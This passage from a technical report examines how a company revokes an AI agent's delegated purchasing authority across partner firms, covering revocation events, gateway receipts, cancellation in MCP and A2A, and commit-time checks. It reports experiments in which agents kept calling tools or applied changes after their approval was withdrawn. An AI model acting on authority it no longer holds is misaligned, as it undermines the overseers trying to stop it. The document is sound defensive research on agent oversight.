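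B doesn't have to revoke anything when it receives an event. Tulshibagwale and colleagues let each deployment treat events as anything from background information to orders it must enforce.

### What a revocation event can name

Cappalli and Tulshibagwale (2025), in *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0*, define eight types of event. They report that:

- a session has been revoked, established or seen in use
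- the claims in a token have changed
- somebody has created, changed, revoked or deleted a credential such as a password
- a login has become stronger or weaker
- a device has started or stopped complying with security policy
- the risk level of a user, device or other subject has changed

None of these is specific to an agent or a delegation. The closest is "session revoked", and A's notice to B at noon might look like this:

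```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.a.example",
  "aud": "https://login.b.example",
  "jti": "event-0412",
  "iat": 1796644800,
  "txn": "stop-parts-dec-07",
  "sub_id": {
    "format": "complex",
    "user": { "format": "opaque", "id": "purchasing-manager" },
    "application": { "format": "opaque", "id": "agent-a" }
  },
  "events": {
    "https://schemas.openid.net/secevent/caep/event-type/session-revoked": {
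      "event_timestamp": 1796644800
    }
  }
}
```

The "sub_id" claim identifies whose sessions B should end. In this case, it covers every session that belongs to both the manager and A's agent, including the agent's work on the office chairs. The "txn" claim identifies the underlying cause, so A can use the same value in every event it sends about this stop and match the events later.

The specification has no standard field for a task. A and B can agree on an extra one, but they have to decide what B should do if its software doesn't recognise the field. By default, B must make its best effort with whatever it understands. Software that ignored the task would stop the chairs too, and software that also ignored the agent would end all the manager's sessions at B. A can instead declare the field critical, and B must then discard any event in which it can't process that field. This prevents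 over-revocation, but if B hasn't updated its software, it won't stop the purchase at all.

Identifying a particular token may be more precise. The framework lets an event identify a token by its issuer and "jti" value. A could identify the assertion it issued for the parts purchase, and B could look up the access token it issued in return. B can do this only if it recorded which assertion the access token was for when it issued the token.

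The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) covers events for revoked sessions and changed credentials, but a product can comply without supporting every use case. Before relying on a claim of compatibility, A should ask B whether its software can receive and enforce "session revoked".

### Microsoft's continuous access evaluation

Microsoft runs a large system of this kind for Entra, its identity service. According to Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026), the company made it generally available in January 2022, more than three years before CAEP became final. When an administrator revokes a user's sessions, Entra notifies the services that user works with. Once notified, a service rejects the user's unexpired token, and the application has to go back to Entra, which prompts the user to log in again.

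According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation*, the company aims to respond to events in near real time, but they can take up to 15 minutes to spread through its systems. Because it relies on these events to end access, Microsoft lets access tokens last up to 28 hours in sessions that use continuous access evaluation, instead of the default one hour. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) still quoted the 28-hour limit in September.

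Microsoft maintains that the longer lifetime makes applications more stable without weakening security. It had tried shorter lifetimes and found that they made services less reliable without removing the risk. This holds as long as the service receives the event. If it doesn't, a token with 27 hours left could keep working for 27 hours, whereas an ordinary token would expire within an hour. A company that extends its token lifetimes because it has subscriptions therefore depends much more on those subscriptions.

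The delay also depends on the change an administrator makes. Disabling an account or revoking all of a user's refresh tokens triggers an event. Removing the user from a group may take up to a day to take effect, so Microsoft advises administrators who need an immediate result to revoke the user's sessions as well. Reversing a mistake takes time too. After an administrator disables and re-enables an account, SharePoint and Teams typically take 15 minutes to recognise it again, and Exchange takes 35 to 40. An overseer who is unsure whether an agent is at fault should consider this recovery time.

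The system covers much less when agents or other companies are involved. It doesn't support guest accounts, which companies commonly use to share files with outsiders, so B's staff could keep access to A's documents until their tokens expired. For software with its own account, Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities* lists support only for requests to Microsoft Graph, the programming interface for Microsoft's cloud data. An agent that places orders in A's own order system wouldn't be covered. Entra sends revocation events for such software when an administrator disables or deletes its account, or when Entra rates the account as high risk. The developer also has to opt in, and both the application and the service it calls must support the system.

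### A revocation request that cascades

Chen and Su (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 Agent Authorization Explicit Revocation*, wanted to give authorization servers a request designed for agents. The two work at China Mobile and published the individual draft in April. They object that RFC 7009 handles one token at a time, doesn't pass a revocation on to the agents below and returns too little information. Their request names an agent, a reason and a "cascade_depth":

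```json
{
  "agent_id": "urn:agent:a:purchasing",
  "reason": {
    "code": "WRONG_PARTS_LIST",
    "description": "Stop the purchase of 7 December"
  },
  "cascade_depth": -1
}
```

A depth of 0 revokes only the named agent, and −1 revokes every agent below it, however far down. The caller can also suspend an agent for a set number of seconds or remove only some of its scopes. In the parts purchase, the manager could suspend ordering for an hour while still letting the agents read prices.

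The server replies with the number of agents and tokens it revoked, a list of those agents, and any failures. In the draft's example, revoking one agent also revokes three agents below it and 15 tokens in total. This reply is more useful to an overseer than a 200 status code alone, because the manager could see whether C's ordering agent was on the list.

However, the request specifies an agent and a depth, while VERA's rule starts from a delegation. A server that only counted levels down from the agent would perform a tree cascade and cut off shared agents that others still authorise. Limiting the depth doesn't solve this, because a shared agent may be one level down and an agent that needs stopping may be three levels down.

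Chen and Su promise support for agents in different trust domains, but they define only the request to one server and its reply. They also leave out the hardest part, which is how A's server would find C's agent and get C's server to act. The reply could therefore give the status "completed" with no failures because A's server had no record of C's agent. The security section contains only "TBD", so the draft doesn't yet deal with an attacker who uses one request to shut down a company's agents. The draft was set to expire on 29 October 2026.

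### The 12:00 revocation, message by message

The most complete route that A, B and C could build from finished specifications uses Shared Signals. In the table, C has subscribed to B's events and B has subscribed to A's, both with push delivery. The times are illustrative. T1, T2 and T3 are the tokens that A's login service issued to the agents of A, B and C for A's systems.

| Time | What happens | What can stop the message here |
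|---|---|---|
| 12:00:00 | The manager orders the stop. A's login service revokes T1, T2 and T3, and A's order system, which checks every order with it, refuses C's agent from the next order on. | Nothing outside A, as long as A's records link all three tokens to the purchase |
| 12:00:01 | A's login service puts a "session revoked" event on B's stream. | B never created a stream, or didn't add the manager or agent to it |
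| 12:00:02 | A sends the event, and B's server confirms receipt. | A had paused or disabled the stream, or B's server is down |
| 12:00:03 | B's server finds the token that A's agent uses at B and revokes it. It also stops issuing assertions that B's agent could use at C for this purchase. | B can't match the event to its own records, or treats it as information only |
| 12:00:04 | B's server puts a new event on C's stream. | C hasn't subscribed to B, or B doesn't pass revocations on |
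| 12:00:06 | C's server revokes the token that B's agent uses to call C's ordering agent. | C can't match the event to its own records, or doesn't enforce it |

To pass the revocation on to C, B has to write a new event, because the one from A names B as its audience and describes the manager and the agent in terms that C may not recognise. The framework does not require B to do this. C could subscribe to A directly, but only if A and C already knew about each other. They would also have to agree on how to identify the purchase, since C's token probably names B's agent and not A's.

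If B hasn't subscribed, A never sends the message. The order system still refuses C's agent at noon, so nobody can commit more of A's money there. A can also use the RFC 7009 request to revoke its own agent's token at B. But B's agent can keep sending work to C's agent until its token expires, or for longer if it has a refresh token. C's agent can also still buy parts through C's supplier accounts.

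If B has subscribed but C hasn't, the message goes no further than B. B's agent can't get a new assertion for C, but its existing token keeps working there until it expires. A can't tell this apart from a complete stop, because in both cases the only reply it receives is B's confirmation at 12:00:02.

A can find the first of these gaps before it has to revoke anything. Its login service has a record of which companies have created a stream, so it can refuse to issue an assertion for B's authorization server unless B has a working subscription and has recently acknowledged a verification event. B's agent then couldn't receive work from A until B could receive revocations. A can't see whether C has subscribed to B, so B would have to apply the same rule to C.

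## Checking that every access point has applied the revocation

When B's server confirms at 12:00:02 that it has received Company A's notice, B's agents may still have all their access. Companies often check agents' calls at gateways, which allow or refuse each call to a tool. To avoid contacting the login service before every call, a gateway may keep its own copy of which agents have which permissions. B's server can therefore store A's notice while a gateway behind it still uses the old copy.

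The same thing can happen inside a single company. *Google API keys keep working after you delete them* (Leon, 2026) describes ten trials in which the security company Aikido deleted a key for Google's cloud services, then sent three to five requests a second with it until Google's servers had refused them for several minutes. The deleted keys kept working for a median of about 16 minutes. The shortest time was nearly eight minutes, and one key worked for nearly 23. Google told users in its deletion dialog that a deleted key "can no longer be used to make API requests".

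Some servers refused a deleted key within seconds while others still accepted it, so a single test could mislead. In one trial, only 5% of requests succeeded a minute after deletion, so a user who tried the key once then would probably have been refused and assumed the key had stopped working. Google first closed the report as "won't fix", then reopened it in May 2026 as an urgent bug. Google's service account keys, a different type of credential, stopped working in about five seconds, so the size of its systems doesn't explain the longer delay.

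### Six stages from the decision to the effect

*Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) divides a revocation into six stages, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Stage | What has happened | Example at noon |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation | A's login service has revoked the authority for the parts purchase |
| C1 | The sender has put a signed notice in a queue that survives a restart | A's notice to B is waiting on the stream |
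| C2 | The receiver has acknowledged the notice | B's server has replied to A |
| C3 | The receiver has verified the notice and stored it permanently | The notice is in B's database |
| C4 | Every gateway has installed the refusal and issued a receipt | All of B's gateways now refuse the agent |
| C5 | No effect that the revocation should prevent has come through any gateway during a stated period | Nobody has ordered parts through B's gateways between 12:00 and 12:15 |

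A revocation is complete when C0 holds and both C4 and C5 hold for every gateway. C1 to C3 only track the notice in transit.

Existing standards provide confirmations for the early stages. A reply under Shared Signals is evidence of C2, and the optional completion message in Parecki's Global Token Revocation confirms only that the authorization server has finished its own work.

C4 doesn't guarantee C5, because a call that a gateway let through before applying the revocation can still be carried out afterwards. *When Does Authorization End?* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) showed this in Kafka, a widely used system for passing messages between programs. Santos-Grueiro paused a write request just after Kafka had authorised it, then deleted the permission. Every server in the test applied the deletion, but Kafka still carried out the request when it resumed.

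C5 doesn't guarantee C4 either. If the ordering service behind a gateway has crashed, no orders go through, but the agent may be able to order again when the service restarts.

### Why evidence that ends at C3 can't settle the outcome

Liu and colleagues prove that no checker can tell from C0 to C3 alone whether a revocation worked. They compare two cases with the same signed notice and records up to C3. In the first, every gateway installs the refusal and denies every call. In the second, the connection between the receiver and one gateway fails, so that gateway keeps the old permission and one call takes effect.

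A checker that has only the records up to C3 gets the same input in both cases, so it must give the same answer. If it reports "complete", it is wrong about the second case, and if it doesn't, it fails to certify the first. Keeping more detailed records of the early stages, or waiting longer before reading them, doesn't help.

The checker needs either evidence from the gateways or a guarantee about how they behave. Deochake's heartbeats provide one such guarantee. A service that follows the protocol refuses an agent within about 40 seconds after the agent's parent stops sending heartbeats, even if no revocation notice arrives. Without a guarantee like this, A needs receipts from the gateways. If a receipt is missing, A knows which gateway to investigate, but no protocol can make a gateway apply a notice while it is completely disconnected.

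### The experiment with eight gateways

To measure what a broken connection does, Liu and colleagues set up 16 machines in Amazon's cloud. Eight were gateways, and two were receivers that each passed revocations to four of the gateways. Two more ran Keycloak, an open-source login server, and its database. Another two ran the services that the calls acted on, one of which created files while the other added database rows. The last two sent the calls and broke the connection.

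The researchers used 225 calls, each of which would create one file or one row if a gateway allowed it. They repeated three phases:

1. **Normal delivery.** They logged a user out of Keycloak, which sent a signed "session revoked" event to both receivers. The receivers passed it on to their gateways, and the researchers then sent all 225 calls.
2. **Fault.** They did the same with a firewall rule on one receiver that blocked only its revocation traffic to its four gateways.
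3. **Recovery.** They removed the rule, waited for the four missing receipts and sent the calls again.

During the fault, the affected receiver could still get notices from Keycloak, and its gateways could still handle calls. This mattered because a general outage would also have prevented the effects, making the revocation appear to work. The researchers also counted the files and rows instead of relying on the gateways' replies.

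One set of three phases made a block, and the normal and fault phases swapped places in every other block. The researchers ran 30 blocks, then built a second set of 16 machines and ran 30 more. Both runs gave the same totals:

| Phase | Notice at the affected receiver | Receipts from its four gateways | Calls allowed per block | Calls allowed in 30 blocks | Effects in 30 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
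| Normal delivery | Acknowledged and stored | 4 | 0 of 225 | 0 of 6,750 | 0 |
| Fault | Acknowledged and stored | 0 | 112 of 225 | 3,360 of 6,750 | 3,360 |
| Recovery | Acknowledged and stored | 4 | 0 of 225 | 0 of 6,750 | 0 |

The experiment's layout determined that 49.78% of calls would take effect during the fault. The researchers assigned calls to the eight gateways in rotation, so the four cut-off gateways got 28 each, for a total of 112. If the receiver had served only two gateways, the figure would have been about 25%. The percentage therefore isn't a failure rate, and the experiment doesn't show how often such a connection breaks in practice. The identical totals in all 60 blocks are much weaker evidence than 60 independent incidents would be.

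The notice was acknowledged and stored in every phase, and only the gateway receipts distinguished the fault from a successful stop. The same pattern appeared in a second test, run on one machine with different software for the gateways' decisions and for the fault. Again, 112 of 225 calls took effect.

The sender may also stop sending a notice before every gateway has applied it. In a related test, Keycloak marked a notice as delivered once the receiver had acknowledged it, although one gateway still allowed all 225 calls. Polling couldn't retrieve that notice because it was no longer pending. A and B could avoid this by keeping each notice pending until the gateways' receipts arrive, or by letting gateways read a list of revocations themselves.

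### What an agent did after the revocation

Liu and colleagues fixed the 225 calls in the main experiment in advance, so the calls could not change in response to a refusal. They therefore also tested an agent that chose each call after seeing the result of the last. The agent ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small, older OpenAI model, and worked on ten file and database tasks from MCPMark, a benchmark for agents that use MCP tools. They ran each task twice with normal enforcement and twice with the fault, and revoked the agent's authority after its first tool call finished but before it received the result.

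| | Normal enforcement | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the agent made later calls | 17 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Later calls | 31 | 344 |
| Later calls allowed | 0 | 344 |
| Changes to files or databases | 0 | 145 |

The agent made about two further calls per active run when the gateways refused it and about 19 when they didn't. It tended to give up soon after a refusal, so a working revocation also reduced the number of attempts. With the fault in place, many of the calls changed nothing, but A would still have to count those that read data if it were worried about its parts list leaking.

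The test used one small model on one machine, and the agent completed only four of the study's 60 tasks, a total that includes runs without a revocation. A more capable agent might respond to a refusal by looking for another way to finish, such as using C's own supplier accounts. The researchers built the receivers, the main experiment's gateways and the software that matched a Keycloak logout to an agent's authority, so other companies' products may fail in different places.

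### A procedure for the parts purchase

A can turn the six stages into a check that it prepares before the agents start work.

1. **List the access points.** Suppose the list contains A's order system and parts list, two gateways at B and two at C. B has to supply its own entries and obtain C's.
2. **Require a receipt from each one.** The receipt should identify the access point, the withdrawn delegation and the notice, and give the time at which the refusal took effect.
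3. **Watch for effects over a stated period.** If all the tokens expire by 12:15, the period should run from 12:00 until at least then.
4. **Report one of four results.** These are complete, partial, unknown and violated.

The list must not change during the check. Otherwise B could remove a gateway that hadn't replied, which would improve the result without stopping any agent. B should register any new gateway with A before an agent uses it. The result covers only the listed access points, so a gateway that B forgot to list could keep accepting calls after A had reported a complete stop.

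The times on the receipts may also have legal value. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a company that has presented an agent as authorised can remain bound under common law to a third party that deals with the agent in good faith and without notice of the revocation. A receipt from a supplier would help show when that supplier had notice.

A gateway's log is a poor substitute for the database of orders as evidence of what a call did. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a service that records its decision on each tool call before replying. Across 70 runs with deliberate faults, 4,548 decisions reached the client after its two-second deadline and 287 recorded requests got no answer, so a recorded approval didn't mean that the call had run.

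A log can also lack an entry for something that did happen. When Shaw let the database confirm records before saving them to disk, crashes erased the records of seven decisions that clients had already received. The log still passed its integrity check, which could detect altered entries but not entries missing from the end.

A needs outside suppliers' records to check the orders that C's agent places with them. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that the service receiving a request sign a receipt for it. C's agent and its operator couldn't forge such a receipt without the supplier's key. But somebody could still withhold one, as Liu and colleagues point out, so a lack of receipts doesn't prove that the agent placed no new orders.

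An idle agent provides no evidence of whether the revocation worked, so in the three normal runs where the agent made no later calls, the researchers recorded no result instead of counting a successful stop. A can prepare for this by including a test agent in the purchase. After noon, the test agent can use the withdrawn authority to send harmless calls, such as price enquiries, to each access point. It should send several to each, because the tests on Google's keys showed that servers behind the same address can give different answers.

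A can then use the four results like this:

| Result | When it applies | What A does next |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Every receipt has arrived, the period has ended, the evidence about effects is complete, and no access point allowed a call | Closes the check |
| Partial | At least one receipt is missing, with no known call allowed | Contacts whoever runs that access point and restricts its use |
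| Unknown | Every receipt has arrived, but evidence about effects is missing | Gets the missing records or waits for the period to end |
| Violated | An access point allowed a call, or an effect occurred | Finds the effect and tries to reverse it |

Suppose five receipts arrive within ten seconds, but C's second gateway doesn't reply, so the result is "partial". At 12:03, that gateway accepts an order from B's agent, and once C reports it, the result changes to "violated". The gateway's receipt arrives at 12:06, but the result stays "violated" because somebody still has to cancel the order. If the gateway had accepted nothing, the result would have been "unknown" at 12:06 and could have become "complete" at 12:15.

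Liu and colleagues built software that applies these rules and compared it with two simpler methods in eight prepared cases, only one of which was a complete stop. One method treated storage at the receiver as completion and was wrong in seven cases. The other treated a full set of gateway receipts as completion and was wrong in five. The full rules made no errors, but the researchers wrote both the cases and the expected answers, so this mainly confirms that the software follows its design.

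### Blocking or allowing calls while receipts are missing

Somebody has to decide whether C's second gateway should keep accepting calls while its receipt is missing. The gateway can't detect a broken connection from silence alone, so a rule to refuse calls when in doubt works only if updates are due at regular intervals, even when nothing has changed. Like Reece's requirements, *Mandato* (2026), a proposed system for enforcing limits on agents, sets a maximum age for revocation data, after which the checkpoint refuses calls.

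Refusing calls when a credential's status is unknown is called failing closed, and allowing them is called failing open. Web browsers faced the same choice when checking whether a website's certificate had been revoked. ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014), a post by a Chrome developer, explains why browsers failed open. Status servers sometimes didn't respond, and hotel Wi-Fi login pages often blocked them. If browsers had failed closed, an attack on one status server could also have made many websites unreachable.

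But an attacker who could intercept a user's traffic, and so use a revoked certificate, could usually block the status check too. The check therefore failed when it mattered most, and the post calls it "completely useless". Chrome had already stopped making these checks by default in most cases. Others have since moved away from online checks, partly because they reveal which sites people visit. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) announced that the certificate issuer Let's Encrypt had switched off its status service and would publish only lists of revoked certificates. Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025) describes how Firefox now checks revocations without revealing which sites its users visit.

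For agents, the risk of failing open depends on whether they can interfere with the check. C's agent probably can't cut the connection between A's order system and A's login service, though it might overload the login service with requests. If the agent has wide access to C's network, it may be able to stop revocations from reaching C's gateways. *Sovereign Execution Broker* fails closed so that an attacker can't keep an old certificate working by isolating the broker.

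But failing closed can cause a large outage. In June 2025, a faulty policy update crashed the service that checks authorisation and usage limits for requests to Google Cloud, and requests failed around the world. According to Google's account, reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), one large region took up to two hours and 40 minutes to recover. Ventrata's customers had trouble with checkout and payments. Google promised to redesign the service to fail open.

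More reliable delivery of revocation notices can ease this tradeoff. Liu and colleagues simulated 1,000 gateways in which a fault cut off 20% from the operator's notices. When gateways checked the status on every call and refused the call if the check failed, 20% of legitimate service was lost. When gateways could instead recover missed notices from each other or from a shared log, they lost no legitimate service and allowed fewer than one revoked call each on average. With half the gateways cut off, this method still allowed fewer than two revoked calls per gateway, but it exceeded the researchers' limit on messages.

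A company that hasn't considered the choice may end up with a product's default setting. If Microsoft's login service fails, a backup service extends existing sessions by default, using details such as group membership from when each session began. The backup service still receives revocation events, so users whose access was revoked by an administrator stay locked out. Microsoft warns that turning this default off for a policy aimed at one group can also block people outside the group, because the backup service can't check group membership.

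The system that Shaw tested lets each company choose what happens to an agent's calls when the decision service doesn't respond. Its makers recommend refusing calls for any role whose policy the company enforces, but by default the product lets a call run and records that nobody checked it. Across 17,810 calls during three kinds of fault, no call for a role set to refuse ran without a recorded approval, a protection that a buyer who kept the default wouldn't have had.

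A company can also decide by type of action whether to allow calls it can't check, as Reece suggests for the age of revocation lists. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a proposed infrastructure for agents, lets services display old data during an outage but requires them to reject, suspend or hold high-risk calls whose status they can't confirm. If C holds orders for parts, it should check each one against fresh revocation data before releasing it, or the faulty purchase could resume when the connection returns.

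If C's second gateway failed closed, it would also block the office chairs, but A and B can be more selective because they know which purchase they want to stop. B can stop sending parts orders to that gateway, or send them through C's other gateway, which has already applied the revocation and will refuse them.

C's gateway should also log why it refused each call. *Beyond Policy Engines* (2026) separates calls refused because of a known revocation from those refused because the gateway couldn't establish the credential's status. A should count only the first kind as evidence that the gateway has applied the revocation. A gateway that refuses calls because its data is too old may accept them again as soon as it gets an update that doesn't include A's revocation.

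## Halting work that no longer needs the revoked credential

Suppose by 12:15 every access point on Company A's list has sent its receipt and refuses the agents' calls. Parts can still arrive, because some of the work passed its last check before noon and some never depended on A's authority.

### What can carry on when every token is dead

| Kind of work | In the parts purchase | Who can stop it |
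|---|---|---|
| Queued message | At 11:59, B's agent puts an instruction to confirm some bearings in C's queue. C's software acts on it at 12:06 without checking B's token again. | C |
| Scheduled job | At 11:30, B's agent schedules a job that will reorder any missing parts at 13:00. | B |
| Reservation awaiting confirmation | At 11:50, C's agent reserves 400 bearings. The supplier turns the reservation into an order at 12:20 unless somebody releases it. | C or the supplier |
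| Order already accepted | A's order system accepts an order at 11:58 and will send it to the supplier at 12:30. | A, until 12:30 |
| Copied data | B's agent copied the parts list at 10:30. | B can delete its copy, but not copies it has sent to others |
| Work under B's or C's own credentials | C's agent buys housings through C's supplier account, and B's agent searches price databases with B's API keys. | C and B |
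| Work under another customer's authority | C's agent adds A's bearings to a bulk order that it is placing for Company D. | C or D |

Queued messages, scheduled jobs, reservations and accepted orders remain in effect after a revocation if the system checks the agent's authority only when it accepts the work.

A can hold the 11:58 order by itself. For the rest, it needs help from B, C or a supplier. It may not know what to ask for, because A2A doesn't show a caller what the other agent has queued or reserved. A could require B and C by contract to keep a list of what they have queued or reserved for each task.

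### Asking B and C to cancel

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has separate procedures for cancelling short and long jobs. Under MCP's *Cancellation* (2026), the client cancels an ordinary request by closing the connection on which it is waiting for a response or, if the tool runs as a local program, by sending a notice. The server should then stop working on the request, but it may ignore a notice if it has already finished or can't cancel the request.

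Longer jobs can use an optional extension, under which the server returns a task ID and the client polls for progress. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, a server must acknowledge a request to cancel a task but is "not obligated to actually stop the work". The task may still show as "working" afterwards and may even end as "completed". The client may stop tracking the task as soon as it has sent the request, but an overseer should keep the task ID and continue polling until the task reaches a final status.

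Killing A's agent closes its connections. A remote server must treat that as cancelling an ordinary request, but a task continues, because clients are supposed to be able to crash, restart and resume the task.

A server that tries to stop the work may not be able to. The Model Context Protocol's C# software development kit, for example, passes a cancellation signal to the tool, and the tool's code has to respond to it.

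Cancellation is similarly limited in A2A. Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the server tries to cancel the task, but success isn't guaranteed, and the agent may not support cancellation at the stage the task has reached. According to Ghumare, the caller gets an error if the task has already finished. A should then look up how the task ended and find any orders it placed.

According to Google Cloud's *Method*, a reference page for developers, callers should expect no more updates about a task after a supported cancellation. This covers only the updates, so orders could continue without them.

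Each A2A request also names a single task at a single server. If B's agent has given part of the work to C's agent, B's software has to send C a separate request.

*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) reports that, in tests of open-source agent frameworks, actions could still take effect after a run had been reported as cancelled or timed out. A should therefore start checking for orders when it receives a successful reply.

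A's agent needs a valid token at B to cancel its task there. If A's revocation notice arrives first and B revokes that token at 12:00:03, the agent can no longer send the cancellation. A should therefore block new orders in its own system at once, send the cancellation to B, and send the revocation notice a second or two later without waiting for B's answer. Alternatively, B can agree to cancel the affected tasks itself whenever it receives a revocation notice.

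### Work that has already passed its check

A late revocation can stop a piece of work only if it comes before what Santos-Grueiro calls the effect frontier, the last point at which a system can still prevent the effect. For the 11:58 order, this is 12:30, when A's order system sends it to the supplier. If the system checked the agent's authority only at 11:58, a revocation at noon won't stop the order by itself, even though it comes before the frontier.

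In the Kafka case, a paused write went ahead after its permission was gone. Santos-Grueiro also tested five other routes from an approval to an effect, two of which resemble the parts purchase.

One test was in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines. Just after a request to create a configuration record passed the permission check, the test paused the request and then deleted the permission. Kubernetes rejected a new request, so the revocation appeared to have worked. But when the test released the paused request, Kubernetes created the record in all 30 trials.

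The other was in NATS, a system that passes messages between programs. The test emptied a queue while one program was still handling a message from it. NATS then reported no stored, pending or unacknowledged messages, but the program still published its result, again in all 30 trials. C could likewise empty its queue at 12:01, truthfully report that the queue was empty, and still confirm the bearings at 12:06 because a program had already taken the instruction.

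The study tried three remedies, each suited to a different fault.

| Remedy | How it works | Unwanted effects without and with it | In the parts purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bind | Ties an approval to one exact version of a thing, or to one effect | GitHub merged code that had changed since its approval in 25 of 25 replays without it, and in none with it | C's order must match the parts list that the manager approved |
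| Re-enter | Checks the authority again after anything relevant could have changed | Kubernetes: 30 of 30 without, 0 of 30 with | A's order system checks the 11:58 order again at 12:30 |
| Fence | Refuses new work and waits for work in progress before reporting that the revocation is done | NATS: 30 of 30 without, 0 of 30 with. Kafka: 10 of 10 without, 0 of 10 with | C reports success only when no program is still handling an instruction for A |

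In every case, the authorised work that the tests required still finished.

If an order is halfway through at noon, a fence may let it finish and delay the confirmation until it has. The "0 of 30" counts only effects that came after the report of success, so it would not include that order. The fence is still useful to A, because the list of orders to cancel is complete once the confirmation arrives.

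The Kafka fence cut the volume of messages the system could handle by 15% to 19%. When the servers' records were up to date, it usually confirmed a revocation about 19 milliseconds after Kafka deleted the permission. This covered one user's writes to one topic on a fixed set of servers.

Santos-Grueiro chose the six routes for variety, so the results don't show how common such gaps are. The same person wrote the system models and the tests, and a route missing from the models could still be open.

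### Checking authority at the moment an order takes effect

The second check is most reliable when it happens in the same operation as the change it authorizes. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) calls this commit-time authorization. A service applies a change only if at least one complete, current approval covers exactly that change, and it performs the check and the change as one indivisible step. A's order system could do this with a database transaction that confirms the manager's approval and records the order, so that no revocation can fall between the two. The Kubernetes remedy left a small gap there because its second check was separate from saving the record.

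A single approval has to meet every condition, because a system can otherwise combine parts of two approvals. Suppose the manager approved version 7 of the parts list, later approved version 8, and then withdrew the approval for version 8. The approval for version 7 is still live, but the list is now at version 8. If a system checks separately whether a live approval exists and whether some approval names the current version, both checks will pass, and the system will accept an order that no live approval covers.

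This kind of fault occurs in real products. The study collected 17 security advisories for three agent products in which an approval didn't cover what the agent eventually did. In one case, OpenClaw, one of the three products, ran a queued action even though its policy had become stricter while the action waited.

When the approval is at one company and the effect at another, no single database can hold both. The study's solution is a reservation, a permission for one exact operation that works once and expires quickly. (This is separate from the reservation that holds the bearings.) For each purchase, A's login service would issue a permission that lasts, say, 60 seconds, and C's ordering system would use it up in the same transaction that places the order. A stops issuing these permissions at noon, but one issued at 11:59:59 could still work until 12:00:59, plus up to twice the error in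 the companies' clocks.

Such permissions could also give A some control over C's own supplier account. C would configure its ordering system to require a fresh permission from A before using the account for A's purchases. This works only if every order goes through that system. If C's agent has the supplier's API key, it can order directly from the supplier without A's permission.

The study also tested what agents do when an approval stops being valid during a task. The instructions allowed each agent to make a change only while the approval held. Partway through, the test withdrew the approval or changed something it depended on. The table shows how often the agent made the change anyway on a service that didn't recheck the approval.

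| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Could look up the status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Fable 5's totals are smaller because its provider refused to answer some of the requests. Most of the models rarely looked up the status unprompted, so giving an agent a way to check isn't enough. A plain notice helped much more. So A should tell the agents at noon that the purchase is off, as well as blocking them. The notice takes almost no effort to send and can reach work that A can't block, but it can arrive too late. In 12 of Qwen's 15 failures after a notice, the model had sent the change before the notice could reach it.

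Services that did recheck applied no unauthorised changes, as their design guarantees. Operations that took about 50 milliseconds took, on average, less than a millisecond longer with the study's software than with a more direct check.

### Accounting for everything that started from one approval

A recheck protects only one service. To know that the whole purchase has stopped, A needs evidence that covers all three companies and the messages between them. Zhu and Wang (2026) use a counterexample in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* to explain why the usual signs of a stop don't provide that evidence.

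Suppose a program at another company works for two customers. The first customer's task puts a message in the program's queue and makes a reservation with a provider. The overseer then receives a successful reply to a cancellation request, revokes the token and sees the local process exit. The program can still read the message and turn the reservation into an order.

Shutting the program down would prevent the first customer's order but also interrupt the second customer's work. If the program keeps running, it might finish that order under the second customer's authority.

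Zhu and Wang propose a procedure that ends in what they call root-scoped quiescence. The root is the original source of the authority, here the manager's approval of the parts purchase. Quiescence means that the withdrawn approval can no longer cause any new effect, even if programs are still running for other reasons. The procedure works like this:

1. A records permanently that the approval has ended, and from then on nobody can issue or extend authority under it. The same record fixes which systems have to answer and which messages under the approval were already on their way between companies.
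2. Each company identifies the tasks, queued messages, scheduled jobs and reservations that currently rely on the approval.
3. Each system that can cause an effect installs a block. A's order system does this, and so does C's connection to its suppliers. After its block is in place, a system refuses anything that relies on the old approval. It also issues a receipt for each relevant operation that it accepted earlier.
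4. The companies account for every message between them. Each message has a unique number, and there must be exactly one final record for it, showing that the recipient accepted it, refused it or let it expire. If the recipient accepted it, the resulting work goes on the recipient's own list.
5. Shared work may continue only if some other current authority is enough for it. The company that runs the work makes a new authorisation decision for exactly the same operation and records the change.
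6. A verifier combines the companies' signed statements and answers "stopped", "not stopped" or "undetermined".

The record in the first step doesn't itself block orders, so an instruction already in C's queue could still produce an order at 12:00:20 if C's block went in at 12:00:30. The verifier can still return "stopped" later, provided C has a receipt for that order. As with a fence, "stopped" means A knows about every order, but somebody may still have to cancel some of them.

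The companies have to count messages because checking each queue separately can miss one. B can correctly report that its outgoing queue is empty just before it sends a message, and C can correctly report that its incoming queue is empty just before that message arrives.

Under VERA's principle, an agent keeps authority that comes from another valid source. The rule for shared work applies this principle to each operation separately. If Company D wants the same bearings and its own approval covers them, C's agent can continue that part of the bulk order for D. It can't keep A's bearings in the order merely because it also works for D.

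The answer is "not stopped" if the verifier has evidence that something is still open, such as the 13:00 reordering job. It is "undetermined" if evidence is missing and nothing is known to be open. A timeout never changes either answer to "stopped".

### Why some suppliers can never be certified

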